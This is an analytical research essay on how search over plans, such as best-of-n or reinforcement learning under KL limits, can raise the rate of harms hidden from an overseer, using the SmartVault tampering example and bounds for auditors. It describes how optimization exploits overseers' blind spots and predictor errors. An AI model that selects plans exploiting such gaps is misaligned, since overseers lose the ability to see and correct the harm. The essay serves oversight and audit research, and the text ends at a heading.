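# Estimating how strongly realistic search pushes plans toward an overseer's blind spots

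## What has to be estimated, and why honest answers do not settle it

An AI system can decide what to do by search. It generates many candidate plans, an overseer scores them, and the system carries out the one with the highest score. The overseer may be a person, a person assisted by other AI tools, or a reward model (a learned model that stands in for a person's judgement). No overseer takes account of everything. A blind spot is a feature of a plan or its outcome that matters for harm but does not enter the score correctly, and a hidden harm is a serious harm that comes from a blind spot. Even a system that picked plans at random would occasionally pick one with hidden harm. The concern about search is that the highest-scoring plan may carry hidden harm more often than a random plan would, and one can try to estimate how much more often.

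### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and actuators that its owner cannot work out how to use them against a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. The system is built around a predictor, a learned model that takes camera footage and a plan, meaning a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out the plan. People judge the forecast footage, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search looks for a plan whose forecast looks good. The overseer consists of the people and the model of their judgements. The base policy is the process that proposes plans before any are scored. The simplest way to search with it is best-of-n, which draws n plans from the base policy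 and keeps the one that scores highest.

The weakness is that people judge an action sequence by the footage, although they care about what happens in the room. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera, can look as good as one that stops the thief. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans might get past any number of sensors. They also consider it dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

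Christiano and colleagues propose asking questions instead. If the predictor correctly forecasts footage from a camera that someone has tampered with, its computation presumably represents the tampering somewhere. A reporter is a component that uses the same computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest reporter translates what the predictor represents as true into terms that people use. Christiano and colleagues fear a reporter that instead predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. The two kinds of reporter agree on every example that people can label with confidence, so the labels alone do not distinguish them.

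Training an honest reporter is an unsolved problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a training strategy that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally on the training distributions may produce an imitator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as it makes mistakes on some other distribution. Experiments have not solved the problem either. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of techniques for getting truthful answers from language models without reliable human labels, and found none that coped dependably with three realistic complications.

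### What an honest reporter leaves open

Suppose somebody does solve this problem and the reporter is honest. The SmartVault then evaluates a plan to release a gas that will stop the thief but make the guards ill some weeks later.

The estimate concerns harm that the overseer misses even when the reporter is honest, either because the predictor is ignorant of it or because the overseer doesn't ask about it. In the first case, the predictor may have no data on the gas and forecast healthy guards, so when the overseer asks whether anyone will come to harm, the reporter honestly answers no. In the second, the predictor may represent the guards' illness, but the overseer asks only about the diamond, and the reporter truthfully answers that it is safe. The estimate leaves out concealment, where the predictor represents the illness and the reporter still answers that no one will come to harm, because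 an honest reporter would not give that answer.

An agent can be honest and still be ignorant, by definition. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable, and as truthful if it gives the correct value. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee passes their report on, he is honest but wrong. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base their safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* on an honest predictor, and they also state that honesty in their sense "allows for fallibility". Their predictor approximates the best conclusion that can be drawn from its data. It can be wrong because it has too little data, bad starting assumptions, or too little computing power to get close to that conclusion. They exclude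 harms from such honest mistakes from their argument, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

The definition that Friedl and colleagues use also has a consequence for rare harms that they do not discuss. If an honest answer gives only the most probable value, then a reporter whose predictor puts the chance of illness at 30% must answer that the guards will stay well. An overseer can avoid this by asking for probabilities. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose uses them, withholding an output when the predicted harm from releasing it exceeds the predicted harm of abstaining by more than a set margin. Probabilities make a good forecast useful as a warning, but they do not help when the predictor puts the chance of illness at one in a billion because its training data never included the gas.

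Better predictors should make ignorance rarer, but no amount of capability supplies an observation that nobody has made. Friedl and colleagues show that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. However, their theorem requires that the agent's observations be enough to single out the correct answer, and this is in doubt with a new substance or an unfamiliar plan.

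The predictor may also forecast the footage correctly and still lack the information the overseer needs. In the discussion under the announcement of the SmartVault report by ARC, the Alignment Research Center, one commenter pointed out that a predictor which treats a tampered state exactly like the normal state it imitates has no latent knowledge of the difference. The reply was that the predictor must have reasoned about the tampering to forecast the step into that state. Both points seem right, but they apply to different moments of the same plan. Once the camera permanently shows a recording, the diamond's location no longer affects the footage, and a predictor that has learned only to forecast footage doesn't need to keep track of it. An honest reporter might then say yes when asked whether the diamond is in the room, but it would also say yes when asked whether anyone will tamper with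 the camera, so whether the overseer finds out depends on which question it thinks to ask.

In the original report, Christiano and colleagues aim only for "narrow" elicitation, meaning honest answers to questions that already make sense to the person asking and have an unambiguous answer. They acknowledge that this leaves some questions unasked, because important events may occur that people have "no way to ask" about. If tiny machines in Bob's neurons cause him to say 7 when Alice asks for a random number, Christiano and colleagues are content for the reporter to attribute the 7 to randomness. By the same standard, a reporter need not distinguish environmental noise from a clever plan that works for reasons beyond human understanding.

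Christiano and colleagues see that someone could exploit this. In their example, a marketer who wants as many paperclips in the world as possible skilfully chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them, yet no step in between looks wrong to anyone who examines it. They do not expect the reporter to flag the advertisement. They base their hope on such manipulation being "rare by default", since it happens only when somebody selects actions very carefully. They therefore sketch a defence that compares the many futures that look equally good beforehand and distrusts the unusual one in which the viewer ends up loving paperclips. They call it their best current guess and say much work remains.

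The observation about rarity should be considered separately from the defence. Hidden harm of this kind may be very uncommon among plans that nobody has selected, but a search selects plans. We therefore cannot infer that the harm will also be rare after a search unless we know what the search does.

### Why the winning plan is not a typical plan

A predictor can be accurate on average and still mislead a search. A plan's score is its real merit plus the predictor's error, and the search selects on the score alone. If a thousand plans were equally good, their scores would differ only because of these errors, and the highest score would go to the plan the predictor overrated most. Real plans do differ in merit, so the winner is usually better than average too, but among plans of similar merit the search favors those the predictor overrates.

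Recent work on robot planning describes this in a setting very close to the SmartVault, in which a learned model forecasts the results of action sequences and a planner searches among them. According to *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026), the planner keeps concentrating on action sequences that the model's errors make look better than they are, including errors that are rare in the training data, whatever optimization method it uses. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) gives a reason. Nothing keeps a planner that adjusts its actions step by step to improve the forecast near the behaviour the model was trained on, and it often ends up in regions where the model had little or no training data and predicts badly.

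Researchers measure the gap between predicted and actual results by restoring a simulator to the same starting state and running the plans that the model favours. In *CriticJEPA* (2026), a planner in a simulated maze refined its actions over up to 90 steps, and the extra optimization mainly improved the model's own score, with much less effect on what happened when the actions were executed. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar effect on a smaller scale, where a single step away from a recorded action, in the direction the predictor favoured, could be enough to produce a physical outcome that departed from the target.

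*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison. The study took 300 action sequences from each of 64 starting states per task and ranked them twice, by the outcome that a model called LeWorldModel predicted and by the outcome that execution produced, both measured in the model's internal representation. Across four tasks, the two top-30 lists shared an average of 2.58 to 4.05 plans, while two random lists of 30 from 300 would share 3 on average. So at the top of the ranking, where a search makes its choice, the predictions were hardly better than chance at finding the plans with the best realized outcomes. The model would presumably rank a fresh sample better, because these 300 sequences came from the last round of its own search and had already survived selection.

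Min and colleagues also explain why a low average error is poor reassurance. Part of a predictor's error is common to all the plans from a given start, and part varies from plan to plan. The common part made up most of the error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task in a larger test. Yet in six of those 14, removing only the varying part led to better choices than removing only the common part, even though it left more total error. In a separate study with LeWorldModel, removing only the common part worked better on two tasks. A search depends on the predictor getting the differences between plans right, which the usual accuracy figures do not measure separately.

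All of these experiments measure whether a simulated robot reaches its goal. They support the claim that search can favour a predictor's mistakes, but they provide little evidence about serious harm, which may or may not accompany the mistakes that raise a score. Bengio and colleagues consider serious harm, but they set aside the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, which is where a search over plans would take place. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors. A search over plans does not need coordinated errors, because it can continue until it finds a plan that one error happens to favour.

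### The amplification factor

Two quantities are enough to state the estimate. The base rate is the share of unselected plans from the base policy that carry a hidden harm. The amplification factor is the chance of hidden harm in a selected plan divided by the base rate. Hence:

chance of hidden harm in a selected plan = base rate × amplification factor

This is true by definition, so it is not evidence about any system, but it is useful because it splits one question into two that need different evidence. The original question can't be answered by inspecting the selected plans and counting the harmful ones, because the overseer has by assumption already looked at them and seen nothing wrong. The base rate describes ordinary proposals from the base policy, which outside auditors can study without running the search. The amplification factor depends on how hard the search selects and on how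 the overseer's score relates to the harm.

A factor of 1 means that selection makes no difference to the chance of hidden harm, and a factor above 1 means that the search raises it. The factor can fall below 1 if, for instance, harmful plans tend to be clumsy in ways that the overseer notices and marks down. Both the factor and the base rate depend on the overseer. If the owner of the SmartVault starts to ask about the guards' health, and the predictor has the information to answer, then the effect of the gas is no longer a hidden harm and no longer counts towards the base rate. One therefore has to fix the base policy, the overseer and the search before quoting any number.

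I will use one example for all the steps. A base policy proposes plans, and one in a million of them carries a hidden harm. The overseer uses an honest reporter. The search is best-of-n with n = 1,000, so it draws 1,000 plans independently and keeps the one with the highest score. The one-in-a-million rate is an assumption, chosen to be small enough to sound safe. With an amplification factor of 1, the expected number of hidden harms among 10,000 plans selected and carried out is 0.01. With a factor of 50, it is 0.5.

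To find out which factor is realistic, one first measures how hard the search selects, usually with KL divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the distribution of plans. One then estimates the base rate and whether hidden harm tends to raise a plan's score, which is the least certain part of the estimate. Finally, one checks how errors behave at extreme scores, compares the result with experiments in which researchers optimized against imperfect reward models, and corrects for searches stronger than a thousand independent draws.

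## Measuring how hard a search selects

The search in the running example draws 1,000 plans and keeps one. The number of candidates is the simplest measure of how hard it selects, but this measure has no obvious counterpart when a system improves a single plan step by step, or when training changes what the system proposes. Researchers therefore also use KL divergence, which applies to any kind of search, and the winner's gain in score, measured in standard deviations of the scores of unselected plans. For best-of-n, the number of candidates determines the KL divergence, and also the gain in score if the scores follow a known distribution. Even so, a limit on the number of candidates restricts hidden harm much more than the corresponding limit on KL divergence does.

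### Counting selection in bits

The practice of counting optimization in bits goes back to a blog post. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asked how small a target an optimizer hits. Suppose we know how an agent ranks the possible outcomes, and how likely each outcome would be without the agent. We take the outcome it achieved and add up the probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high. Then:

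bits of optimization = log₂(1 / chance of an equally good or better outcome without the agent)

An outcome in the top thousandth corresponds to about 10 bits of selection and one in the top millionth to about 20, because each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that qualify.

Readers objected that the measure doesn't account for effort. One complained that it leaves out the number of trials. Another compared two tasks, each with an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be equal, which leaves two solutions and gives 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant-sounding music file. This seems much harder, but it has many more solutions and so gives fewer bits. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only test random solutions. His measure compares the result with random choice. This suits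 the estimate of hidden harm, because the danger of a selected plan depends on which plan it is, not on how long a computer took to find it.

In another commenter's example, which is more troubling here, an AI's only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads at the next toss. By Yudkowsky's measure, the AI can exert about one bit of optimization, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds machinery around the sun to make sure the coin is gone. The measure reflects only how highly an outcome ranks, and a ranking can leave out hidden harms.

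### KL divergence and the best-of-n formula

KL divergence measures how much the search changes the distribution of whole plans, including features that the score ignores. For each plan, we divide the probability that the search selects it by the probability that the base policy proposes it, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the plans that the search selects. It is zero if the search leaves the probabilities unchanged. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2.

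*Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022), an OpenAI post by Hilton and Gao, gives a case that connects this with Yudkowsky's measure. A search that keeps drawing plans until one falls into a chosen set has a KL divergence equal to the negative logarithm of the set's probability under the base policy. If the search accepts the first plan from the top thousandth of scores, its KL divergence is ln 1,000, which is 6.9 nats or about 10 bits. Best-of-1,000 selects a little less sharply, because the plan it picks is in the top thousandth only 63% of the time.

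The formula for best-of-n is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a proof based on percentiles. Let u be the share of unselected plans that score below a given plan. For a random plan, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile is below u only if all n candidates are below u, which happens with probability uⁿ. The search therefore multiplies the probability of plans at percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Since ln u averages −1/n over the winners, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000 this is 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.909 nats, or 8.5 bits. For large n, (n − 1)/n is almost exactly 1, so a KL of K nats corresponds to about e^(K+1) candidates.

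The KL values do not quite match Yudkowsky's measure. On his measure, the best of 1,000 draws averages 10.8 bits, but a single random draw averages 1.4 bits by chance, whereas its KL divergence is zero.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers have used as an exact equality, is an upper bound. In the paper's example, the base policy outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 has the higher score. Best-of-n then outputs 1 almost always once n is moderately large, and its true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. Mroueh shows that the formula is exact if every plan has its own score and the scores vary continuously, so that ties do not occur. For a finite set of plans, Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where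 δ is the probability of the most likely plan. For n = 1,000, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 nats if no single plan has a probability above about five in a billion. Long written plans can easily meet this condition.

Their result still assumes that different plans get different scores, but many overseers give different plans the same score. Suppose the overseer gives marks out of ten, and 5% of unselected plans get full marks. Among 1,000 candidates, about 50 will get full marks. If the search picks one of these at random, its choice is a random plan from the top 5%, with a KL divergence of ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Searching a million candidates would not raise this figure. Coarse marks therefore limit how hard a search can select, provided that nothing else breaks the ties in favour of particular plans.

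### What the selection buys in score

If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected top score of n independent draws, in standard deviations above the mean, is the average of x weighted by n·φ(x)·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the chance of a draw below x. For n = 1,000 it is 3.24. This is slightly higher than 3.09, the score that one plan in a thousand exceeds, because the top score is sometimes far above 3.09.

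One can also ask how much any search could gain for the same KL divergence. Mroueh proves that a divergence of K nats can raise the mean score by at most

σ × √(2K)

if the scores of unselected plans have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The bound is easiest to understand when the scores themselves are normal. Sliding the whole bell curve up by d standard deviations without changing its shape costs d²/2 nats, so K nats pay for a slide of √(2K). Mroueh stresses that no better algorithm can break the limit, though heavier tails would raise it.

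| Candidates (n) | KL in nats | KL in bits | Expected top score, in standard deviations | Most that this KL could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.43 | 4.27 | 4.47 |

The KL columns assume no ties, and the score columns assume a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, best-of-n gets more than nine tenths of the gain possible at the same KL divergence in every row. The last row comes from the OpenAI post, where Hilton and Gao report that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 candidates to reach the same KL divergence, they note.

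Real scores may not be normally distributed, but for moderate n one can measure the gain directly. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes how to estimate the expected best of n runs from a single pool by averaging the best scores from every subset of size n. In its example of five runs, the expected best is 5.4 for one run, 7.1 for two and 9 for all five. Once the scores are sorted, a simple formula gives the share of subsets in which each run scores highest, so there is no need to go through the subsets one by one. Dividing the gain over the one-run average by the pool's standard deviation puts it on the same scale as the table. The method only works for n up to the size of the pool, so with 200 scored plans the gain at n = 1,000 would still have to be extrapolated.

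### The ceiling on hidden harm

A selected plan can carry a hidden harm only if at least one of the n candidates carries it. Each candidate does so with a probability equal to the base rate, p, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. Hence:

chance of hidden harm in the selected plan ≤ n × p

The amplification factor of best-of-n is therefore at most n. This bound holds for any overseer, even one who is incompetent or prefers harmful plans, and it also applies to any other feature of a plan.

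In the running example, the ceiling is 1,000 × one in a million, or one in a thousand. If the system carries out 10,000 selected plans, the expected number with a hidden harm is at most 10, compared with 0.01 if it had chosen plans at random. The ceiling is low enough to be informative, but it offers little reassurance if the harm is serious.

The search multiplies the probability of a plan at score percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, so harm can become at most n times as common. With 1,000 candidates, this factor is 1,000 at the very top of the scale, 368 at the 99.9th percentile and only 0.04 at the 99th, where the search almost eliminates plans. The factor exceeds 1 only above about the 99.3rd percentile, so the search makes hidden harm more common only to the extent that harmful plans score in roughly the top 0.7%. Harm becomes the full 1,000 times as common only if harmful plans outscore practically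 everything else. The ceiling can be much lower than n if the overseer's marks are coarse. For example, if 5% of plans get full marks and the search picks among them at random, no harm can become more than 20 times as common.

The gain in score is a poor guide to this ceiling. Going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 raises the expected top score by only about one standard deviation, but it raises the ceiling on hidden harm sixtyfold. The win rate, meaning how often the selected plan outscores a random one, is even less informative. Beirami and colleagues show that it cannot exceed n/(n + 1) for n candidates. That limit is already 98.5% at n = 64 and 99.9% at n = 1,000, so harder selection can barely raise the win rate further.

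To use the ceiling, one has to count every plan that could have won. If an operator runs best-of-64 four times and keeps the result she likes best, n is 256. The count must also use the same unit as the base rate. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, one candidate can be the output of a team of AI agents, scored by the best verified submission of any member. Ten such teams count as ten candidates only if the base rate is for team outputs, because each team has already selected among its members' submissions.

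### Why a limit on KL divergence allows much more

Best-of-60,000 has a KL divergence of about 10 nats and can make a harm at most 60,000 times as common. A different policy with the same KL divergence can exceed that limit by concentrating its change on a few plans.

Suppose a policy raises the chance of hidden harm from p to q. It does so at the lowest cost in KL if it multiplies the probability of every harmful plan by the same factor, q/p, and scales down all the harmless plans equally. The cost is then

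KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Let p be one in a million and q be 76%. The harmful plans contribute 0.76 × ln 760,000 = 10.29 nats, and the harmless ones contribute 0.24 × ln 0.24 = −0.34 nats. The total is 9.95 nats, just within a limit of 10. At q = 77%, the total would be 10.10 nats, over the limit. An arbitrary policy at 10 nats can therefore select a harmful plan about 76% of the time, whereas best-of-60,000 can do so at most 6% of the time.

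The same calculation for the other rows gives the following limits, again for a base rate of one in a million:

| Candidates (n) | KL in nats | Most hidden harm under best-of-n | Most hidden harm under any policy with that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.0004% | 6% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.0064% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.1% | 48% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 6% | 76% |

The gap arises because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and logarithms grow slowly. Making harmful plans 760,000 times as likely adds only 13.5 to the logarithm, and this counts toward the average in the 76% of cases where the policy selects one. Best-of-n cannot target harmful plans this way because it selects on scores alone. It favours all plans near the top of the scale, whether or not they are harmful, and it cannot multiply any plan's probability by more than n.

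The last column shows the worst case a KL limit allows, and a real system may be nowhere near it. A policy would reach it only by singling out the one harmful plan in a million and leaving everything else alone, which is unlikely unless it was rewarded for exactly that. But a system's KL divergence alone isn't enough to rule it out. This matters especially for reinforcement learning, which uses its KL divergence differently from best-of-n. The OpenAI post summarizes the general point as "not all nats are equal".

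Other measures of distance give tighter limits. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses coverage, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. Best-of-1,000 has a coverage of about 500. From coverage alone, we can conclude that a policy with a coverage of 500 has at most a √(500p) chance of hidden harm, where p is the base rate. For a base rate of one in a million, this limit is 2.2%, compared with 48% from the KL divergence and 0.1% from the number of candidates.

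*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the same name for a more direct measure, the probability that a policy's output is at least M times as likely under that policy as under the base policy. For best-of-n, this probability is zero for every M above n. For the policy that selects harmful plans 76% of the time, it would be 76% even at M = 760,000. When harms are rare, a developer would tell an auditor more by reporting this probability for a few large values of M than by reporting a KL figure.

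### How many candidates systems draw

Best-of-n is common. Huang and colleagues describe it as widely used in the later stages of training frontier models, and Sriraman and Block call selection by a learned reward model standard practice where nobody can check answers directly. Published work mostly uses fewer candidates than the running example. The OpenAI post mentions best-of-4 and best-of-64 for WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that browsed the web to answer questions. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) tests a coding model with up to 128 attempts per problem, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) discusses budgets of up to 256 samples. Beirami and colleagues regard values of n below 1,000 as the range of general interest.

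All of these are research settings, and a commercial system may draw fewer candidates or many more. Compared with them, a search with 1,000 candidates is strong but not extreme. If the ceiling is the only limit, a search with 256 candidates could raise a base rate of one in a million to at most about one in 3,900. Best-of-60,000 is mainly useful for comparison with reinforcement learning.

### What correlated candidates are worth

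A thousand candidates may be worth fewer than a thousand if they resemble one another. The usual correction in *When More Sampling Hurts* is

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the successes of two attempts at the same problem. However many attempts one makes, the effective number stays below 1/ρ. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) measured such correlations early in the training of several language models. Four answers to the same prompt were worth 3.4 independent ones for Mistral-7B and 3.2 for Llama3.1-8B, but only 2.0 to 3.1 for a group of Qwen2.5 models. A value of 2.0 corresponds to ρ = 1/3, and the formula then implies that even 1,000 answers are worth only three.

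Substituting this three for n in the ceiling would be wrong, because the correction is for how precisely a set of answers estimates an average success rate, not for how high the best of them scores. If the scores are normal and any two candidates have a correlation of 1/3, each score is the sum of a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part moves all 1,000 scores equally, so it doesn't affect which one is highest. The expected top score falls from 3.24 standard deviations to 2.65, about what 150 independent draws would give.

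The correlation arises because some prompts are easy and others are hard, even though the model typically draws its answers to a given prompt independently. Hidden harm may cluster in the same way, which affects how close a search can get to the ceiling. A base rate of one in a million could mean that every task has one harmful plan in a million, or that one task in a thousand has one harmful plan in a thousand and the rest have none. In the clustered case, best-of-1,000 would find at least one harmful plan in 63% of the dangerous tasks, so the chance of selecting one is at most 0.063% overall, compared with 0.1% without clustering. In the extreme, one task in a million has only harmful plans, so selection makes no difference and the amplification factor is 1.

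Coding results show how strong such clustering can be. The model that Bagirov and colleagues started from solved 21.1% of the problems in the CodeContests set in one attempt and 54.1% at least once in 128 attempts. If every problem had been equally difficult, 128 attempts would have solved practically all of them. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 25.7% in one attempt but only 51.6% in 128, so the extra attempts helped less than before. Bagirov and colleagues attribute the change to less diverse answers. The base rate of hidden harm should therefore be measured on the model that actually proposes the plans, since training may already have made some harms more common and others almost unreachable, and n does not include that earlier change.

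Candidates can also be less alike than independent draws. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) coordinates a model's answers so that they are more spread out, while each one still follows the model's usual distribution, with the aim of getting the same performance from fewer samples. Such coordination cannot exceed the ceiling of n, because the candidates' individual chances of being harmful add up to the same total whether or not the draws are independent. At most, it removes the small loss from batches that contain more than one harmful plan. For best-of-60,000 and a base rate of one in a million, this would raise the maximum chance of selecting a harmful plan from 5.8% to 6%. The ceiling fails only when the candidates come from a changed distribution, as they do if the system uses the scores of earlier plans to decide what to propose next.

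## Estimating how common hidden harm is before any search

The ceiling on hidden harm is the base rate multiplied by the number of candidates, so it is only as reliable as the base rate. The running example assumed a base rate of one in a million. To measure it instead, an auditor would sample plans from the base policy and count those with hidden harm. Because the overseer's score misses these harms, the auditor needs a second source of ground truth, and counts a plan only if the auditor uses that source to find serious harm that the score did not reflect.

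Without a second source, a measurement can look well validated and still be wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. After release, they repeated the count on real traffic. Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates. But the same GPT-5 graders labelled the replies in both counts. If the graders overlook some kind of misbehaviour, both rates for it will be close to zero, and the forecast will look accurate.

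### Four sources of truth

The most direct way to estimate the base rate is to carry out randomly chosen plans and wait for the outcomes. If the SmartVault's guards fall ill some weeks later, a doctor can notice even though nobody had thought about the gas. The drawbacks are that people get hurt, the answer comes late, and somebody has to connect the illness with the plan. Records of plans that a system has already carried out are easier to get, but if a search selected those plans, the records give the rate of hidden harm after selection, not the base rate.

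Simulating a plan instead of carrying it out avoids the injuries. Williams and colleagues simulated coding agents' runs by having a language model imitate the responses of the agents' tools. With enough supporting information, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing, so the runs looked realistic to that judge. But a simulator that knows no more about the gas than the predictor does would still show healthy guards.

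A better-informed overseer can instead re-examine a sample of plans. A toxicologist with a week to spend on each plan would catch the gas. Such experts also have blind spots, so the harms they confirm give a lower limit on the base rate, apart from sampling error. If one plan in a million is harmful and the toxicologist wrongly flags one in 10,000, someone must also investigate about 100 false alarms for every real harm. Extra information does not always make much difference. When Williams and colleagues hid the models' reasoning from the graders in a test on public conversations, the average forecast error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which was not a statistically significant change.

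Researchers can also plant a blind spot by choosing a harm they already know how to recognise, withholding the relevant feature from the overseer, and counting how often the harm occurs. The count is trustworthy, but it applies only to the chosen harm and doesn't show how many blind spots nobody has thought of. Planting is more useful as a test of the other sources. If the toxicologist finds 60 of 100 planted harms, the auditor can assume a detection rate of about 60% for harms of that kind. Canavan and colleagues ran a comparable test on methods for detecting malicious sequences of computer commands, using training sets in which half, 1% or none of the sequences were malicious. Methods that learn without labels did poorly even on the balanced set, and often did worse when malicious examples were rare or absent.

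Disagreement between separately trained predictors is the easiest source of evidence to use. It needs no labels, so an auditor can check for it across millions of plans. If two predictors disagree about the guards' health, at least one of them is wrong, and the plan deserves a closer look. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because predictors with the same gap in their training data make the same mistake. For example, if none of them has data on the gas, they will all forecast healthy guards.

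Canavan and colleagues found that combining several classifiers helped only sometimes. On a set of political claims, one combination tracked truth instead of political leaning, but on a set of online comments it tracked a similarly irrelevant feature. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that taking a majority vote over a single model's repeated answers to arithmetic problems removed random errors but left systematic ones. One model kept failing at a juggling problem whenever 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. Separately trained models should share fewer mistakes than repeated answers from one model, but it would be unsafe to assume that they share none.

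The count therefore has to come from outcomes or from re-examining plans. The auditor can plant harms to estimate how much the re-examination misses, and can use disagreement to decide where to look first if they correct for examining some plans more closely than others.

### What a clean sample can support

Suppose the toxicologist re-examines 3,000 randomly sampled plans and finds no hidden harm. If the base rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about one in 1,000. The sample therefore supports an upper limit of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. In general, for m clean plans,

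upper limit on the base rate ≈ 3 / m

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. To support a limit of one in a million, the auditor needs about three million clean plans.

The upper limit bounds the base rate but does not estimate it. A sample of 3,000 plans would show no harm 99.7% of the time if the base rate were one in a million, and still 74% of the time if it were one in 10,000, so the result hardly distinguishes between the two rates. Some analysts report a best guess anyway. Williams and colleagues add half an event to each count to keep their ratios finite. With zero harms in 3,000 plans, this would give a rate of one in 6,000, which comes almost entirely from the added half.

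Measuring a rate takes more data than bounding it. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million samples. Measuring a base rate of one in a million with the same relative precision would take 100 million.

These figures assume that the second source catches every harm. If it catches only 60%, the auditor needs five million clean plans instead of three million. The figures also assume that plans fail independently, but failures tend to cluster. In three of the cases that Kim and colleagues describe, a single value of one quantity in the problem accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures. Suppose the 3,000 plans consist of 100 plans for each of 30 tasks, and that a dangerous task yields only harmful plans. The auditor then has only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit is nearly 10%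 instead of one in 1,000. It is therefore better to sample one plan from each of many tasks than many plans from a few tasks.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. It draws samples from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer samples this way. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version and reweighted the results. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. If the 156-fold reduction carried over to the running example, which nobody has shown, about 19,000 plans would be enough instead of three million.

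All of these methods depend on someone recognising the failures. Kim and colleagues know the right answers to their arithmetic problems, and Angell and colleagues use a judge model that labels harmful text. Kim and colleagues' procedure also uses the failures it has already found to choose where to sample next, so if a round produces none, the sampling distribution stays the same. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of training a model to produce a given rare behaviour in all its natural variety. No earlier method beat simply sampling until the behaviour appears and then training on the examples, which also requires finding the behaviour first.

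Another method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use it to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. They keep the prompts that produce the longest answers, vary them, select again, and multiply the fractions kept at each stage. Six stages that each keep one in ten would reach an event with a probability of one in a million. Some of their estimates needed only 200 evaluations. But they sample from an artificial distribution of prompts, and state that their probabilities do not estimate how common a behaviour is in actual use. The method also needs a measure that rises gradually towards the event, as answer length does, and an auditor may have no such measure for an unrecognised illness.

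### Forecasting from the highest scores

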